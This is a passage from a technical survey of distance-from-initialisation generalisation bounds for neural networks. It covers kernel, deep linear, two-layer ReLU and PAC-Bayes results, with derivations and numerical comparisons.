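The floor doesn't fall as $n$ grows. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) proves that a similar bound with a general kernel also stays close to a constant for purely random labels, however many examples there are. This is correct for purely random labels, since no amount of data makes them predictable. When labels are only partly random, more data can help a classifier, but the floor stays the same.

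For labels with a simple rule, the bound can fall to zero. If the labels equal $\alpha(\beta\cdot x)^q$, where $q$ is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues proved that

$$\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y} \le 3q\,|\alpha|\,\|\beta\|^q$$

for any number of examples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\|\beta\| = 1$, the main term drops below 0.1 at 1,800 examples for a linear rule and 7,200 for a quadratic one. The distance for a sum of such functions is at most the sum of their distances, so the result extends to many smooth functions. It leaves out odd powers above 1 because they are missing from the power series of this kernel.

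*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) extended the bound to deep ReLU networks in which SGD trains every layer and uses each example once. The new bound is of order $L\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y/n}$, up to logarithms, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Theta$ is the tangent kernel of the whole network. The width has to grow as $n^7$. The proof compares SGD's accumulated loss with that of the best linearised network near initialisation, rather than bounding the capacity of a ball.

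The review *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) notes two strengths of these kernel bounds, that they depend very little on width and that they rise as labels become noisier. It describes the main term of Cao and Gu's bound as non-vacuous but loose, with values close to 1 when more than 20% of the labels are random. It adds that the assumptions are sometimes hard to meet in practice because they require too large a width or too small a learning rate.

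### Deep linear networks

Outside the lazy regime, the gradients change as the weights move, so the calculation above no longer applies. Nagarajan and Kolter started with a simpler case, deep networks without non-linear activations. Such a network can only compute a linear function of its input, but its output depends on the product of its weight matrices and so is not linear in the weights. They saw this case as a minimum test, because if the capacity of the ball grew with width even here, they could not hope for a width-independent bound for ReLU networks.

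For $L$ weight matrices with Xavier initialisation, and with added constants (biases) that start at zero, they proved that the ball of radius $r$ has

$$\hat R = \tilde O\left(\frac{L\,c^L\,(r+1)^L\,\max_i\|x_i\|}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where $c$ is constant up to logarithmic factors. The argument removes one layer at a time. Without biases, every matrix can move outside the signed sum:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,W_L\cdots W_1x_i = W_L\cdots W_1\left(\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\right)$$

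The vector in brackets has an average length of at most $\max_i\|x_i\|/\sqrt n$, because the signs cancel as before. Each matrix stretches it by at most the matrix's spectral norm. By the triangle inequality, this norm is at most about $2+r$, where the 2 comes from the initial matrix and the $r$ from the displacement. Multiplying over the layers gives $(2+r)^L$, which is at most $2^L(r+1)^L$. Biases add a term at each layer, which accounts for the factor $L$.

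The proof needs the spectral norm of the initial matrices because their Frobenius norm grows with width. With $r = 3$ and three square matrices in the middle of the network, the two choices give very different factors:

| Factor from three middle matrices | $m$ = 1,024 | $m$ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the initial spectral norm, $(2+3)^3$ | 125 | 125 |
| Using the initial Frobenius norm, $(\sqrt m+3)^3$ | 43,000 | 301,000 |

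The theorem's bound grows exponentially with depth, though it does not depend on width. With five matrices and $r = 3$, the factor $(2+r)^L$ is 3,125. For 55,000 training images scaled to length 1, the resulting bound on the complexity is 13.

Part of this looseness is easy to remove, because the squared distances of the layers add up to $r^2$, so the layers cannot all move by $r$. The product is largest when each layer moves by $r/\sqrt L$. Using that maximum reduces the factor to 417 and the bound to 1.8, which is still too large to be useful.

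Unlike the linear calculation, the argument also doesn't separate out the starting function. At $r = 0$ the ball contains only the starting network and has zero complexity, but the bound is still of order $L\,c^L/\sqrt n$.

### Why ReLU blocks the proof

The layer-by-layer argument depends on moving each matrix outside the signed sum, which is impossible with a ReLU in between. For example, suppose a single unit with weight $w$ receives the inputs 1 and −1, both with a plus sign. The signed sum of the inputs is zero, so a linear unit's outputs also sum to zero. A ReLU unit's outputs sum to $\phi(w)+\phi(-w) = |w|$, which no multiple of the length of the signed input sum can bound unless $w = 0$.

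A standard argument avoids this for networks with small weights, but it relies on $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$. If a whole layer's Frobenius norm is limited, the worst case puts all of that norm into one unit, and removing a single ReLU introduces only a factor of 2. However, the layer then contributes its Frobenius norm measured from zero, which brings back the factor of $\sqrt m$. In a ball around $W_0$, the units must stay near their separate starting weights, so the worst case no longer reduces to one unit.

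Nagarajan and Kolter proved that a ReLU network's output within the ball is bounded independently of width, by about $c^L(r+1)^L(\|x\|+1)$. ReLU causes no problem in this proof because it never makes a vector longer. But the bound applies to one input at a time, so it doesn't account for cancellation between examples. Used as a bound on Rademacher complexity, it lacks the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so more data would not improve it. They left open whether the ball has a width-independent complexity for ReLU networks.

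### Counting parameters as well as distance

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by using the number of parameters along with the distance. A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, called a kernel (unrelated to the tangent kernel), at every position in an image. The whole layer is still a linear map, so it has a spectral norm. They defined the distance as the sum over layers

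$$D = \sum_{k=1}^L\|\mathrm{op}(K_k)-\mathrm{op}(K_{0,k})\|_2$$

where $\mathrm{op}(K_k)$ is the matrix of the map with kernel $K_k$. This is a different measure from $r$, but a small $r$ keeps it small: for kernels of 3 by 3 pixels, $D$ is at most $3\sqrt L\,r$.

In their basic setting, the inputs have length at most 1, each layer starts with a spectral norm of 1, and the output layer is fixed. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $1/\gamma$ per unit of output, as a loss that penalises margins below $\gamma$ does. The proof has three steps:

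1. If layer $k$ has moved by $D_k$, its spectral norm is at most $1+D_k$. The product of these norms is at most $(1+D/L)^L$, which is less than $e^D$. Moving the weights by a further small distance $\rho$ therefore changes the loss by at most $e^D\rho/\gamma$. ReLU doesn't interfere, because it never increases the distance between two vectors.
2. In a space of $p$ weights, at most $(3D/\rho)^p$ small balls of radius $\rho$ cover the ball of radius $D$. All the networks in a small ball have nearly the same loss, so it is enough to control one network from each.
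3. For $N$ fixed networks, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the largest generalisation gap by order $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. To keep the loss within $\varepsilon$ inside each small ball, $\rho$ has to be $\varepsilon\gamma e^{-D}$. This makes $\ln N$ equal to $p\,\big[D+\ln(3D/\varepsilon\gamma)\big]$.

The logarithm turns the exponential $e^D$ into $D$. With a more careful version of the third step, Long and Sedghi proved that for $D \ge 5$

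$$\text{gap} \le C\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(D+\ln(1/\gamma)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. For $D$ below 5, the main term of their bound is $C(D/\gamma)\sqrt{p/n}$ instead.

Unlike the theorem for linear networks, this result covers ReLU and has no exponential factor in the depth. Because the weights are shared, neither $p$ nor the bound depends on the number of pixels. In one example, every layer starts as the identity and training adds the same small amount to every kernel entry. This bound grows in proportion to depth, while an earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grows exponentially with depth and also grows with the size of the image.

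But the bound still depends on the parameter count $p$. With a million weights, 50,000 images, $D = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is about $10C$. With the same numbers of weights and images, the version for small distances drops below 1 only if $D$ is less than about $0.22/C$. The linear calculation avoids $p$ because directions in which the outputs barely change add almost nothing to the signed sum of gradients, whereas the covering argument counts every direction equally, whether or not it affects the output.

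Long and Sedghi compared the bound with the generalisation gap of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of channels, the learning rate and the batch size, and averaged each setting over five random starts. The gap increased with the product $pD$, consistent with the bound. It stayed almost flat as they added parameters, which they attributed to a fall in $D$. The bound itself would stay flat only if $D$ halved every time $p$ doubled.

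## Can a distance-based bound avoid growing with width?

For two-layer networks, the capacity of a ball around the initialisation can be bounded without assuming that the network is nearly linear in its weights, and without counting parameters as Long and Sedghi did. Write the network as

$$f(x) = V\phi(Wx)$$

where $W$ is the $m$ by $d$ matrix of hidden weights, $V$ is the matrix of output weights and $\phi$ is ReLU unless stated otherwise. Row $w_j$ of $W$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, and column $v_j$ of $V$ holds its outgoing weights. In this section, $r$ is the distance $\|W-W_0\|$ of the hidden layer alone, and the inputs have length 1.

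The natural target is a bound on the generalisation gap of order $r\|V\|/\sqrt n$, which doesn't contain the width $m$. Several proofs come close, but their bounds can still depend on width through the norm of the displacement, an extra term or the initial weights.

### Adding up the distances of the units

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound for networks of any depth that allows for a nonzero initialisation. It multiplies together the spectral norms of the layers, then applies a correction for how far each layer lies from a reference matrix. The reference can be any matrix chosen before seeing the data, so $W_0$ qualifies. For two layers and a margin of $\gamma$ on the training data, the bound on the gap is, up to logarithms, of order

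$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\|W\|_2\,\|V-V_0\|_{1,2} + \|W-W_0\|_{1,2}\,\|V\|_2\Big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm, and the (1,2)-norm of the hidden displacement is the sum of the distances that the units moved, $\sum_j\|w_j-w_{0,j}\|$. The margin has to appear together with the norms, as Nagarajan points out, because doubling $V$ doubles every margin without changing any prediction. A bound that divided by the margin alone could be made as small as desired by scaling up $V$.

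Bartlett and colleagues computed their bound for AlexNet, a convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, and found that it rose and fell with the excess risk. However, the (1,2)-norm in the bound can grow with width even when $r$ is fixed. If all $m$ units move the same distance, the norm equals $\sqrt m\,r$. For $r = 3$, that is 96 at width 1,024 and 192 at width 4,096. The norm equals $r$ only if only one unit moves. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the bound grew with width mainly because most units in their trained networks moved.

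### A separate radius for each unit

Neyshabur and colleagues traced the problem to proofs that use only how much a whole layer can stretch its input. They split the network into units instead. The main idea is easiest to see with one output and fixed output weights. Suppose unit $j$ can move at most $\beta_j$ from its start. The limits on different units are then independent, so the supremum in the Rademacher complexity splits into one supremum per unit:

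$$\hat R = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^m |v_j|\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\|w_j-w_{0,j}\|\le\beta_j}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\phi(w_j\cdot x_i)$$

A standard result, the contraction lemma, shows that removing the ReLU here can't lower the average over random signs. This leaves a linear function of $w_j$ in a ball around $w_{0,j}$, and the calculation for linear models bounds its average by $\beta_j\sqrt n$. Therefore

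$$\hat R \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j|v_j|\,\beta_j \le \frac{\|V\|\,r}{\sqrt n}$$

if $\beta_j$ is exactly how far unit $j$ moved. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The argument gets past the ReLU because each unit has its own limit, so the units don't compete for a shared allowance of movement.

The full theorem also lets the output weights vary, with $\|v_j\| \le \alpha_j$, and allows $c$ classes. For a loss that penalises margins below $\gamma$, the complexity is at most

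$$\frac{2\sqrt{2c}+2}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sum_j\alpha_j(\beta_j+s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the root-mean-square value of $w_{0,j}\cdot x$ over the training inputs. The $s_j$ terms appear because new output weights can recombine the initial hidden values, even if the hidden layer hasn't moved.

As with a single radius, the proof has to cover a list of possible values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ chosen in advance. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hidden units $m$, which adds a term of about $3\sqrt{5m/n}$ to the bound. With 50,000 training images, this term alone exceeds 1 once the network has more than about 1,100 hidden units.

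Neyshabur and colleagues thought this term might be an artefact of the proof. In their experiments, it was smaller than the leading term, and theirs was the only bound of those compared that kept falling as the width increased, up to networks with about 100 million weights. The bound ranked the widths in the right order, but its values were far above 1, so it guaranteed nothing about the test error at any width.

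They also derived a version for very wide networks that removes the extra term. It replaces $r$ with a quantity close to $\sqrt m$ times the largest distance any unit moved. This quantity is about the same as $r$ if all units move equally, but can be much larger if a few units account for most of the movement.

### The spectral norm of the displacement is not enough

The spectral norm of a displacement can be $\sqrt m$ times smaller than its Frobenius norm, so a bound that used only spectral norms could be much tighter. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules this out for ReLU networks. For $W_0 = 0$ and $d = m \le n$, there are training inputs on which the complexity is at least of order $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j/\sqrt n$, even if the spectral norm of the displacement is at most the largest $\beta_j$.

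A simplified construction shows why. Take $m$ inputs at right angles to each other, set every output weight to $1/\sqrt m$, and let $W$ be a matrix with orthogonal columns and entries of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Its spectral norm is 1. Apart from one column that may be all positive, each column has as many positive entries as negative ones. ReLU keeps the positive half, so the network outputs

$$\frac m2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} = \frac12$$

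on the corresponding input. Setting a column to zero changes that output to 0 and leaves the others alone. The network can therefore produce any pattern of 0 and ½ on these inputs without its spectral norm exceeding 1.

A linear network with the same limits can't do this. The squares of its $m$ outputs add up to at most 1, so at width 1,024 a typical output is at most about 0.03. The ReLU network's flexibility requires a large Frobenius norm, which reaches 32 if no column is zero. The result supports using the Frobenius norm, but it covers only $W_0 = 0$, so it doesn't establish how large the capacity must be around a random initialisation.

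### Reducing the dependence on width to a logarithm

Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, removed the $\sqrt{m/n}$ term while keeping the Frobenius distance. For a network with one output, their bound on the gap is of order

$$\frac{\|V\|\sqrt{r^2+\|W_0\|_2^2}}{\sqrt n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, some of which contain the width. It holds for ReLU and for any other activation function that acts on each unit separately and has a limited slope.

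Their method, approximate description length, measures capacity in bits. A sender who knows the trained network transmits a random message to a receiver who knows only the initial weights and the training inputs. The receiver uses the message to construct a function. On every training input, this function must match the network's output on average and have a variance of at most 1. If an average of $b$ bits is enough for every network in the class, the gap is at most about $\sqrt{b/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

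For a unit that has moved by $\beta_j$, about $\beta_j^2$ bits are enough to describe the change in its contribution with an error variance of $v_j^2$, so a unit that hasn't moved needs almost none. Describing the whole network takes about $r^2$ bits, and the error variance is $\|V\|^2$ if the units' errors are independent. Averaging about $\|V\|^2$ such descriptions reduces the variance to 1 and takes about $\|V\|^2r^2$ bits in total, which gives the main term of the bound.

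The activation function is the difficult part. If the true input to a ReLU is 0 and a rough description gives $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average input is correct, but the average output is ½ instead of 0. Daniely and Granot corrected this with a chain of increasingly accurate descriptions. The sender picks one link of the chain at random and transmits the difference between its two levels. The more accurate levels need longer descriptions, so the sender picks them rarely and scales them up to compensate. On average, the intermediate levels cancel and only the exact value remains.

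An earlier paper on the method, *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (2019), covers networks of any fixed depth. But its upper bound doesn't apply to ReLU, and the number of examples it requires is proportional to the size of the largest layer.

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, removed even the logarithm of the width. Their result requires a smooth activation function, one whose slope changes at a limited rate, which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. They left open whether smoothness is necessary. They also proved a width-independent bound for deeper networks with general activation functions, but only for $W_0 = 0$. That bound depends on the layers' Frobenius norms measured from zero, which are large after a random start.

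### When the activation function mixes units

All these two-layer results rely on the activation function acting on each unit separately. Daniely and Granot constructed an activation function that also has a limited slope but combines the units. With it, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, up to widths exponential in the input dimension.

Magen and Shamir found a sharper difference between zero and nonzero initialisation for functions $g(Wx)$, where $g$ is any fixed function with a limited slope. If $W_0 = 0$, the number of examples needed for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is exponential in $r^2/\varepsilon^2$ but doesn't depend on width. If $W_0$ is nonzero, no finite number works for every width, even when the spectral norm of $W_0$ is only about $3\varepsilon$ and $r = 1$.

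In the construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes which input the network received, and the displacement adds a code for all the training labels. The function $g$ then uses both codes to look up the label of that input. If $W_0$ were zero, the code for the input would be missing. So for general functions of $Wx$, the capacity of a ball can depend on its centre as well as its radius.

Large capacity doesn't always prevent learning. Magen and Shamir gave a convex version of the problem in which SGD needs only about $r^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples at any width, even though uniform convergence over the ball fails.

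### Width in the initial weights

The bounds of Daniely and Granot and of Magen and Shamir both still depend on the spectral norm of $W_0$. Magen and Shamir explain why this dependence can't be dropped in general. If the hidden layer doesn't move and the activation function is the identity, the network computes $V W_0x$. If $W_0$ also stretches all directions equally, different choices of $V$ can produce any linear function of length up to $\|V\|\,\|W_0\|_2$. Learning such functions takes about $\|V\|^2\|W_0\|_2^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

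For a square layer with Xavier initialisation, $\|W_0\|_2$ stays near 2, but for a hidden layer with a fixed number of inputs $d$, it grows with the width $m$. Kaiming initialisation, a similar scheme for ReLU networks, commonly gives each weight a variance of $2/d$, which makes the spectral norm about $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{m/d})$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 2.8 at width 1,024 and 24 at width 262,144. Unless $\|V\|$ falls to compensate, the bound again grows as $\sqrt m$, even if the hidden layer's weights stay at their initial values.

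Lei and Xie replace $\|W_0\|_2$ with the root-mean-square length of the initial hidden values on the training inputs, which is never larger than $\|W_0\|_2$. They state that this length doesn't grow with width under Kaiming initialisation. This is true for the version that sets the weight variance to $2/m$, but with a variance of $2/d$ the length is about $\sqrt{m/d}$, which grows from 1 to 16 between the same two widths.

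Keeping the output weights near their initial values would help. The initial function would then drop out, as it does in the linear approximation, and this term would contain $\|V-V_0\|$ instead of $\|V\|$. In a nearly linear network, the output layer moves only about $1/\sqrt m$, which would cancel the growth with width. But $\|V-V_0\|$ and $\|V\|$ were close in Neyshabur and colleagues' networks, so the change would have made little difference there.

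### The path norm of the displacement

Lei and Xie's improvement concerns the other term, the one that contains the displacement. For one output, their weighted sum of the units' movements is

$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_{0,j}\|$$

This is the path norm of the displacement. It is the same sum as in the unit-by-unit argument, so it is at most $\|V\|\,r$. The new proof doesn't need a separate limit for each unit to be fixed in advance.

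The proof first separates out the initial hidden layer, which gives the term with the initial hidden values. This leaves the change $\phi(w_j\cdot x)-\phi(w_{0,j}\cdot x)$ for each unit. Let $r$, $\|V\|$ and $\kappa$ now stand for the largest values allowed in the class. The proof then treats units that moved less than a chosen threshold $a$ separately from those that moved more.

1. For units that moved at most $a$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their combined complexity by $\sqrt{5m}\,a\,\|V\|/\sqrt n$. This contains $\sqrt m$, but $a$ can be small.
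2. For units that moved more than $a$, the proof divides each unit's change by the distance it moved. The total is then at most $\kappa$ times the largest signed average of any of these rescaled changes.
3. The proof sorts the distances between $a$ and $r$ into ranges, each ending at twice the distance where it starts. Within one range, dividing by the distance can't inflate the complexity by more than a factor of 2, so the rescaled changes have a complexity of at most $2/\sqrt n$. This sorting by scale is called peeling.
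4. Taking the largest value over $m$ units and $K$ ranges adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log(mK)}$. The number of ranges $K$ is itself only about $\log_2(r/a)$.
5. Setting $a = \kappa/(\sqrt m\,\|V\|)$ cancels the $\sqrt m$ in step 1 and leaves $\sqrt5\,\kappa/\sqrt n$.

The resulting bound on the complexity is

$$\hat R \le \frac{\|V\|\,h_0}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\Big(2+\sqrt5+c_m\,q\Big)$$

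where $h_0$ is the root-mean-square length of the initial hidden values. The number $q$ is at most 1 and is largest when all the inputs point in the same direction. Only $c_m$ contains the width explicitly. If $\kappa = \|V\|\,r$, it rises from 7.8 at width 64 to 11.5 at width 262,144, while $\sqrt m$ rises by a factor of 64.

Lei and Xie illustrate the gain with a network in which every output weight is $1/\sqrt m$ and only one unit moves. Then $\|V\| = 1$, so the Frobenius product $\|V\|\,r$ is $r$, while the path norm is $r/\sqrt m$. The table compares this case with one in which all units move equally, for $m = 1{,}024$ and $r = 3$.

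| Measure of the displacement, including output weights | All units move equally | One unit moves |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2)-norm, Bartlett and colleagues | 96 | 3 |
| Frobenius product, Daniely and Granot | 3 | 3 |
| Version for very wide networks, Neyshabur and colleagues | 3 | 35 |
| Path norm, Lei and Xie | 3 | 0.09 |

The path norm is never the largest of the four, but its advantage over the Frobenius product depends on which units move. The gradient for unit $j$ is proportional to $v_j$, so early in training the units with large output weights tend to move farthest. If the distances are proportional to $|v_j|$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality, and $\kappa = \|V\|\,r$. The factor of $\sqrt m$ in the example is therefore an extreme case, and the path norm may improve on the Frobenius product by much less in networks trained by gradient descent.

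### How tight is the bound?

Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound that allows a nonzero initialisation. Let $r_0$ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector of any unit. For a ReLU network with one output, if $r \ge r_0$, then

$$\hat R \ge \frac{(r-r_0)\,\|V\|}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt n} + \frac{\|V\|\,h_0}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt n}$$

The first term comes from moving only the hidden unit with the shortest initial weight vector. Moving its weights to zero takes a distance of $r_0$, and the remaining $r-r_0$ can take them to any point within that distance of zero. If all the output weight is on this unit, the other units don't affect the output. The class therefore contains every single-unit network whose hidden weights have norm at most $r-r_0$, and the complexity of these networks is easy to bound from below. The second term comes from keeping the hidden layer at $W_0$ and varying only $V$.

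When $r$ is well above $r_0$, the lower bound matches the upper bound for the Frobenius ball up to a logarithmic factor, so no proof that uses only $r$ and $\|V\|$ can give a much tighter bound. A smaller path norm is still useful because it describes a smaller class.

Lei and Xie call the condition $r \ge r_0$ mild because it involves only one unit. But with a variance of $2/d$, each unit's initial vector has a length of about 1.4 at any width. The hidden layer's distance, by contrast, often falls as networks get wider. A very wide network could therefore fail the condition, and the first term would then give no minimum capacity for such a small ball.

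### Bounds below 1 on trained networks

Lei and Xie computed the bounds for two-layer ReLU networks, training separate networks for two tasks. The first was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images, with widths from 64 to 262,144. The second was to tell airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with widths up to 131,072. They scaled every image to length 1 and repeated each run with five random seeds. The largest MNIST network had about 270 million weights, or roughly 20,000 per training image.

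The path norm of the displacement from initialisation changed little with width and was much smaller than the path norm measured from zero. With all constants included, the bound based on the displacement was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting. The comparison included the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, Neyshabur and colleagues, and Magen and Shamir, the last without its smoothness constant. It left out Daniely and Granot's bound, whose constants are hard to track.

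Part of the improvement comes from removing the extra term in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. That term, $3\sqrt{5m/n}$, is already 30 at the largest MNIST width, regardless of how the weights changed during training.

The bound is still below 1 only if the path norm is small. With all constants included, the coefficient of $\kappa+1$ for the widest MNIST network ranges from 0.07 for well-spread images to 0.28 for images that all point in nearly the same direction. Even if the other terms were zero, $\kappa$ would have to be below about 12 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second.

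The training procedure made small distances more likely. Lei and Xie stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, this allows about 1,020 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum of 0.9, an effective learning rate of roughly 0.01. The starting loss is about 0.69, so the time-dependent bound $r^2 \le 2\eta k\,[\mathcal{L}(w_0)-\mathcal{L}(w_k)]$ limits the distance to about 3.8 on MNIST and, by the same estimate, 5.3 on CIFAR-10. These figures are rough because the bound assumes full-batch gradient descent without momentum, but they don't depend on how hard the labels are to fit.

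Networks trained to fit their data exactly would usually have to move farther from initialisation, since the last errors tend to take the most movement to remove. The experiments therefore don't show that the bound would stay below 1 for these interpolating networks, whose generalisation was the original puzzle.

Stopping early also leaves a higher training loss, which the bound on the gap doesn't include. The loss in the bound is zero only for outputs with the correct sign and a size of at least 1, so a correct prediction with an output of size 0.2 still has a loss of 0.8. To bound the test error, we have to add the training loss to the bound on the gap. The total must be below 0.48 to be useful on MNIST, because always answering "1" would be wrong on only 48% of the images. A gap bound of 0.9 is non-vacuous in the usual sense, but it can't show that the network does better than always answering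 "1".

Other methods had already produced bounds below 1 for two-layer networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) obtained them for networks trained with ordinary SGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using two smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Its results apply to networks with fixed weights, but the proofs use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of networks with randomly perturbed weights.

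## Why does squared distance appear when noise is added to the weights?

PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover networks with randomly perturbed weights, use two probability distributions over the weights: a prior $P$, which must not depend on the training data, and a posterior $Q$, which can depend on the data in any way. Researchers usually centre $Q$ on the trained weights. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) stresses that $Q$ does not have to be derived from $P$ by Bayesian inference.

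The bound contains a penalty for the difference between them, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}\right]$$

This is zero if the distributions are the same and large if $Q$ puts most of its probability where $P$ has very little. Write $\hat L(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ for the average training error and average expected error of networks drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every $Q$ satisfies

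$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. A network drawn from $P$ doesn't depend on the data, so its training error is rarely far from its expected error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $\exp(2n\cdot\text{gap}^2)$ over $P$ is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$.
2. For any function $h$ of the weights, the average of $h$ over $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^h$ over $P$. This inequality transfers the guarantee from $P$ to $Q$.
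3. Setting $h = 2n\cdot\text{gap}^2$ bounds the average squared gap under $Q$. The square of the average gap is no larger, so dividing by $2n$ and taking the root gives the bound.

### Two Gaussians of equal variance

Let $P$ be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights $w_0$, and $Q$ a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$, both with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Their densities have the same normalising constant, which cancels in the ratio:

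$$\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)} = \frac{\|v-w_0\|^2-\|v-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A draw from $Q$ is $v = w+\xi$, where $\xi$ is the noise. The numerator is then $\|w-w_0+\xi\|^2-\|\xi\|^2$, which equals $r^2+2\,\xi\cdot(w-w_0)$. The noise averages to zero, so the second term disappears, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The distance appears squared because the exponent of a Gaussian is quadratic. The number of weights doesn't appear. For a distance of 5, 55,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the results are:

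| | $\sigma$ = 0.05 | $\sigma$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 5,000 | 125,000 |
| Bound on the gap | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Bound on the error if $\hat L(Q)=0$, sharper form | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The last row uses a version of the theorem that skips a loosening step in the usual proof and bounds the binary KL divergence between the training and expected error rates by $(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$. If the noisy network makes no training errors, the bound on its error is roughly $r^2/(2\sigma^2n)$ when that number is small. So the bound on test error can scale with the squared distance, whereas the square-root form gives about $r/(2\sigma\sqrt n)$.

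In both forms, the distance matters only relative to $\sigma$. For 55,000 examples, the square-root bound is below 1 only if $r$ is less than about 469 times $\sigma$. Increasing $\sigma$ always reduces the penalty, but too much noise ruins the network's predictions and raises $\hat L(Q)$. The useful scale for distance is therefore the largest $\sigma$ at which training error stays low. This $\sigma$ also measures how flat the loss is around the trained weights, which large comparisons of complexity measures test separately.

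That noise can be much longer than the displacement. In a network with 471,000 weights, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a typical length of 34, almost seven times the displacement's length of 5. Training moves the weights in directions that change the outputs, while random noise spreads over all directions, most of which may hardly affect the outputs.

Measuring distance in units of noise also removes part of its dependence on parametrisation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior doesn't change the KL divergence. In the earlier example of a two-layer network, dividing the hidden weights by $\sqrt m$ reduced the distance from 64 to 1 at width 4,096. It also divides the noise by 64, so $r/\sigma$ doesn't change. But rescaling a trained ReLU unit and not its starting weights transforms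 only the posterior, so the penalty changes even though the network's function doesn't.

### Dziugaite and Roy's experiment on MNIST

Symmetry between hidden units is one reason for Dziugaite and Roy to centre the prior on $w_0$, but a simpler one is that this removes the initial norm from the penalty. Their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. For their network with one hidden layer of 600 units, a prior centred on zero with $\sigma = 0.05$ would give a penalty of about 117,000 before training began, which makes the square-root bound vacuous. They proved that averaging over a set of symmetries can reduce the penalty by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, which is only about 3,200 for all orderings of 600 units. Most of the benefit of centring on $w_0$ in this example therefore comes from removing the initial norm.

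They trained networks with one to three hidden layers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using SGD for 20 epochs. Starting from the trained weights, they then took 200,000 optimisation steps to minimise the sum of the noisy network's training loss and the square-root penalty. These steps adjusted the centre of the posterior, a separate variance for each weight, and the variance $\lambda$ of the prior. The centre of the prior stayed at $w_0$.

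When the variances differ, the penalty gains a second part. With $p$ weights and posterior variances $s_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{r^2}{2\lambda}+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^p\left(\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

The second part is zero only if every $s_i$ equals $\lambda$. If every posterior variance were half the prior's, it would be about 45,000 for 471,000 weights, so $\lambda$ must be chosen well. Dziugaite and Roy chose $\lambda$ from a list fixed in advance, with each value 1% smaller than the last. Making the bound hold for every value on the list adds only about 12 to its numerator if $\sqrt\lambda$ is near 0.05.

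| | 600 units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| KL penalty | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Training error of noisy network | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error of noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| Bound on test error | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

Across the six networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. These are loose, since a bound computed from held-out images would have been about 3%, but they are well below the 50% error of random guessing. The second part of the penalty is never negative, so each penalty also gives an upper limit on the distance. With 600 units, the centre of the posterior was at most 101 prior standard deviations from $w_0$ for true labels and at most 634 for random labels.

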